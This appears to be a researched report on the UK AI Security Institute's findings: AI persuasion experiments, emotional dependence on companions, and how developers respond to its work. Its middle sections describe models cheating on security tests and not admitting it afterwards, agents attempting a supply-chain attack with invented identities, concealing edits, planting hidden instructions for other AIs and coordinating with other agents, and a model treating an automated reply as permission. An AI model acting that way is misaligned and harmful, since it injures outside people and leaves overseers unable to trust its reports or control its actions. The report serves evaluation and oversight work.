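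The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI built for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate. Lying did not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell slightly but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

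*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were paid, with cash prizes for the best, and argued for the same policies as the models. The people each side tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

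| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it says. This is not very reassuring, because someone who wanted to persuade people would not limit a model this way. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost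 unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

It is easier to change how someone rates their opinion on a scale than to change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had already studied whether AI can change behaviour, and the expert comparison included a small test of this with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control conversation, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase achieved by professional canvassers. The sums were small, and participants had only just received the money from the researchers.

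The effects faded considerably. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the expert comparison 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation seems to have a small lasting effect, but the experiments don't show what dozens of conversations over a year would do. They also relied on paid volunteers who agreed to discuss politics with a stranger and did so for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do in ordinary life.

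### Political information and emotional use

AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters about their use of AI before the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32% said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The figure relies on people's memory and does not show whether the chatbots' answers affected anyone's vote.

The institute also ran two randomised trials that compared AI with ordinary web search. Both methods increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost exactly the same amount. This suggests that a chatbot answering a voter's own questions was about as informative as a search engine. The result is compatible with the persuasion experiments, because in those researchers told the models which side to argue. AISI noted that other studies had found more misinformation. These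 trials also can't show what happens if someone secretly instructs a popular chatbot to favour one side.

In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The yearly figure includes people who tried it only once, so the daily figure is a better guide to how many people might be dependent. Even so, frequent use doesn't prove dependence or harm.

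AISI looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a service offering AI companions. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. The posts show that some users are strongly attached, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is, because they came from users upset enough to post in a forum for enthusiasts. Some may also have been exaggerating.

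Studies that follow the same people over time are better suited to that question. Gausen's talk on the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, described a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models that moderately sought a relationship with them, and emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A developer that judged its chatbot by how much users liked each conversation could miss these effects.

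## Rule-breaking during tests, and the institute's influence on developers

In July 2026 the institute reported that all five models it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its security tasks. Within days, agents in another of its tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

### Cheating on security tasks

A security task requires a model to hack, so the institute had to distinguish cheating from legitimate hacking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. Breaking into the target machine is therefore acceptable, but searching the internet for a solution, attacking the machine that the model itself runs on, or probing the testing software for the answer is cheating. The definition does not require an intention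 to deceive.

Another language model read the record of every run and flagged attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gave the rates for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 therefore probably cheated more often than Mythos Preview, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. More capable models did not cheat more, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model can miss cheating. False alarms would instead make the rates too high, though staff revised the monitor several times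 to reduce such errors.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works, often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

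Cheating can inflate a score because an automatic scorer gives the same credit for a stolen flag as for an earned one. Staff read transcripts for all of the institute's published capability results. AISI knows of no cheating that they missed, but it cannot rule out cheating that was good enough to fool them.

Unnoticed cheating distorts some measures more than others. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, cheating can add at most ten percentage points to its single-attempt success rate. It can add much more to pass@N, the chance of at least one success in N attempts. If a model cannot solve a task honestly but cheats on 10% of its attempts, and every cheat works and goes unnoticed, its chance of at least one false success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. The chance is lower if some cheats fail or staff catch them, but results from many attempts still need more careful checking.

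The checking takes time that a developer's release schedule may not allow. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The US institute, now called CAISI, also found that agents could use their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for cheating.

In one run, the institute had accidentally made the task impossible. The model kept going and eventually tried to get into the institute's testing systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but it could have worked against less secure systems.

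### The August 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute disclosed the cause on 4 August, the same day another testing organisation made a similar disclosure, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which staff compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents could use the internet, as a human attacker could. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous security activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

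In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

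Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They investigated and found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. The institute had deliberately given the agents the internet connection, so they did not escape from their sandbox.

The agents seem to have been trying to finish a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no real-time monitoring designed for the test, so it relied on general security checks that detected the traffic afterwards.

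Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%) included an unsanctioned action. The incident matters because it proves that such behaviour is possible, but these percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the activity came from one agent, and some later agents reused what it had left, so the runs were not independent. The institute also could not tell how far the agents believed their targets were real.

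Some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely here, because the institute's account dwells on its own mistakes, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed to the institute that some of the actions had broken GitHub's terms of service. Other organisations had similar trouble. Anthropic found four incidents in its own security tests, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

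The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. It would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Monitoring would run during tests and be able to block actions. Staff would design tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and would check that each task had a permitted solution. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Further security work remained. The institute had also planned an independent review by METR. On 23 October, AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

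### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

The institute next tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before the model's public release, in a setting where no action could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A second language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the entire environment and made up a reply to each of Astra's commands (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026).

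The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In a typical scenario, Astra received a summary of failed attempts at a hard security task and had internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still working on an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

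Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's unsanctioned actions against outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to such actions in early testing, Astra took them in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Its predecessors, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. Astra always got the same automated reply, which didn't answer the request but told it to continue using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

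Souly and colleagues think some of the behaviour may have occurred because Astra recognised the simulation. A model may be more likely to attack if it has inferred that no real people are involved. The classifiers were also off, and the researchers had designed the scenarios to encourage such behaviour. The 29% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Astra would do this for a customer. The comparison with Sol is more informative, but one model may have been better at recognising a simulation.

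In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both OpenAI's and the institute's results can be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in a rare case. OpenAI measured behaviour over a wide range of work, while the institute concentrated on one unusual situation. The rare case still matters because a single successful supply-chain attack could affect everyone who uses the software.

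In December 2026 the institute also reported that models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Evidence of influence on developers

Developers receive the institute's findings privately, so they can act on them without telling anyone. What they have made public is uneven.

Specific fixes are the best evidence that the AI Security Institute influences developers. In September 2025 the institute described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. OpenAI wrote at the time that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to engineering fixes. OpenAI had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but it did attribute definite changes to the institute's work. The UK government claims more broadly that developers use the institute's findings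 to strengthen safeguards in areas such as cyber tasks and agents, but it names no model or flaw in support.

The institute's experts need more and more effort to find a jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence of the institute's influence on developers. Companies have their own reasons to improve safeguards, and they also get reports from other testers.

Developers sometimes cite the institute in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the institute's tests for misaligned behaviour. A citation shows that the developer took the tests seriously enough to report them, though it may not have changed the model as a result.

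Research agreements show even less about particular models, but they give the institute access to data and staff. Its 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind covers shared data, joint publications and research on subjects such as monitoring a model's chain of thought. The institute also has commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere under their wider agreements with the British government. It added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. By July it was attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, which suggests that some developers now let it examine more than the models they plan to sell.

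There is no comparable public evidence that a finding has delayed or changed a release, so the AI Security Institute cannot currently be credited with stopping a dangerous one. The institute's list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026, which briefly summarises most of them, mentions no such case. One could have been kept confidential. A developer that delayed a launch by two weeks to fix a safeguard would have little reason to publicise it, and the institute would probably not be free to.

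The institute has also begun to advise developers on how to work. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent. The institute hoped these could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements.

The institute's influence on ministers is easier to see. On 29 November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this. They also cited evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read both passages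 to a committee of MPs the next day. He then proposed four principles for AI, including that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. Burnham said his intervention had come partly from the institute. The passages he read did not mention a particular test, so they show the influence of the institute's overall judgement more than of any single result.

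### Outside criticism and later practice

The Ada Lovelace Institute has objected that voluntary access lets developers control what the AI Security Institute can test. Press reports in 2024 described developers granting access late or only in part, which gave the objection some support.

Access has improved greatly since then. In its test of GPT-6 Astra, the institute could switch off classifiers and read the full chain of thought. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

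Better access has not settled the objection, because developers can still limit or withdraw it. In the cheating study, the institute lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The interruption of September 2026 showed that a foreign government's request could delay new models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew, and asked whether it was still fit for purpose. The parliamentary committee's November report raised the same problem.

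The Ada Lovelace Institute's other main complaint is that tests of a model in isolation reveal little about the products and workplaces where people use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by researchers outside the AI Security Institute, makes the related argument that it is unclear how well abilities shown in a test carry over to other settings. The AI Security Institute has partly answered this with its surveys of voters and of people who use AI for emotional support, a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, and a pilot study of productivity at work. These show more about how people use AI in general, but they do not test whether a particular hospital's or bank's system is safe.

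Critics also complained about how little the institute published. Raconteur, a business magazine, noted that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models but had released only two detailed evaluations, of Sonnet and o1. The institute has since addressed much of this criticism. In 2026 it published results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 under the models' names, as well as an account of its own security failure. Developers can still limit what other evaluators disclose. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

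Other critics thought the results deserved a much stronger response. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, read the Sonnet report as evidence that Sonnet had dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It stressed Sonnet's results on DNA and protein sequences and the success of public jailbreaks.

Both findings are real, but together they suggest more than the tests showed. Sonnet only slightly outperformed human experts, and only on tasks involving sequences. The jailbreak tests used different questions, so the published results did not show a jailbroken Sonnet giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Center for AI Policy's claim about the safeguards was better supported, and the institute's later jailbreaks confirmed it.
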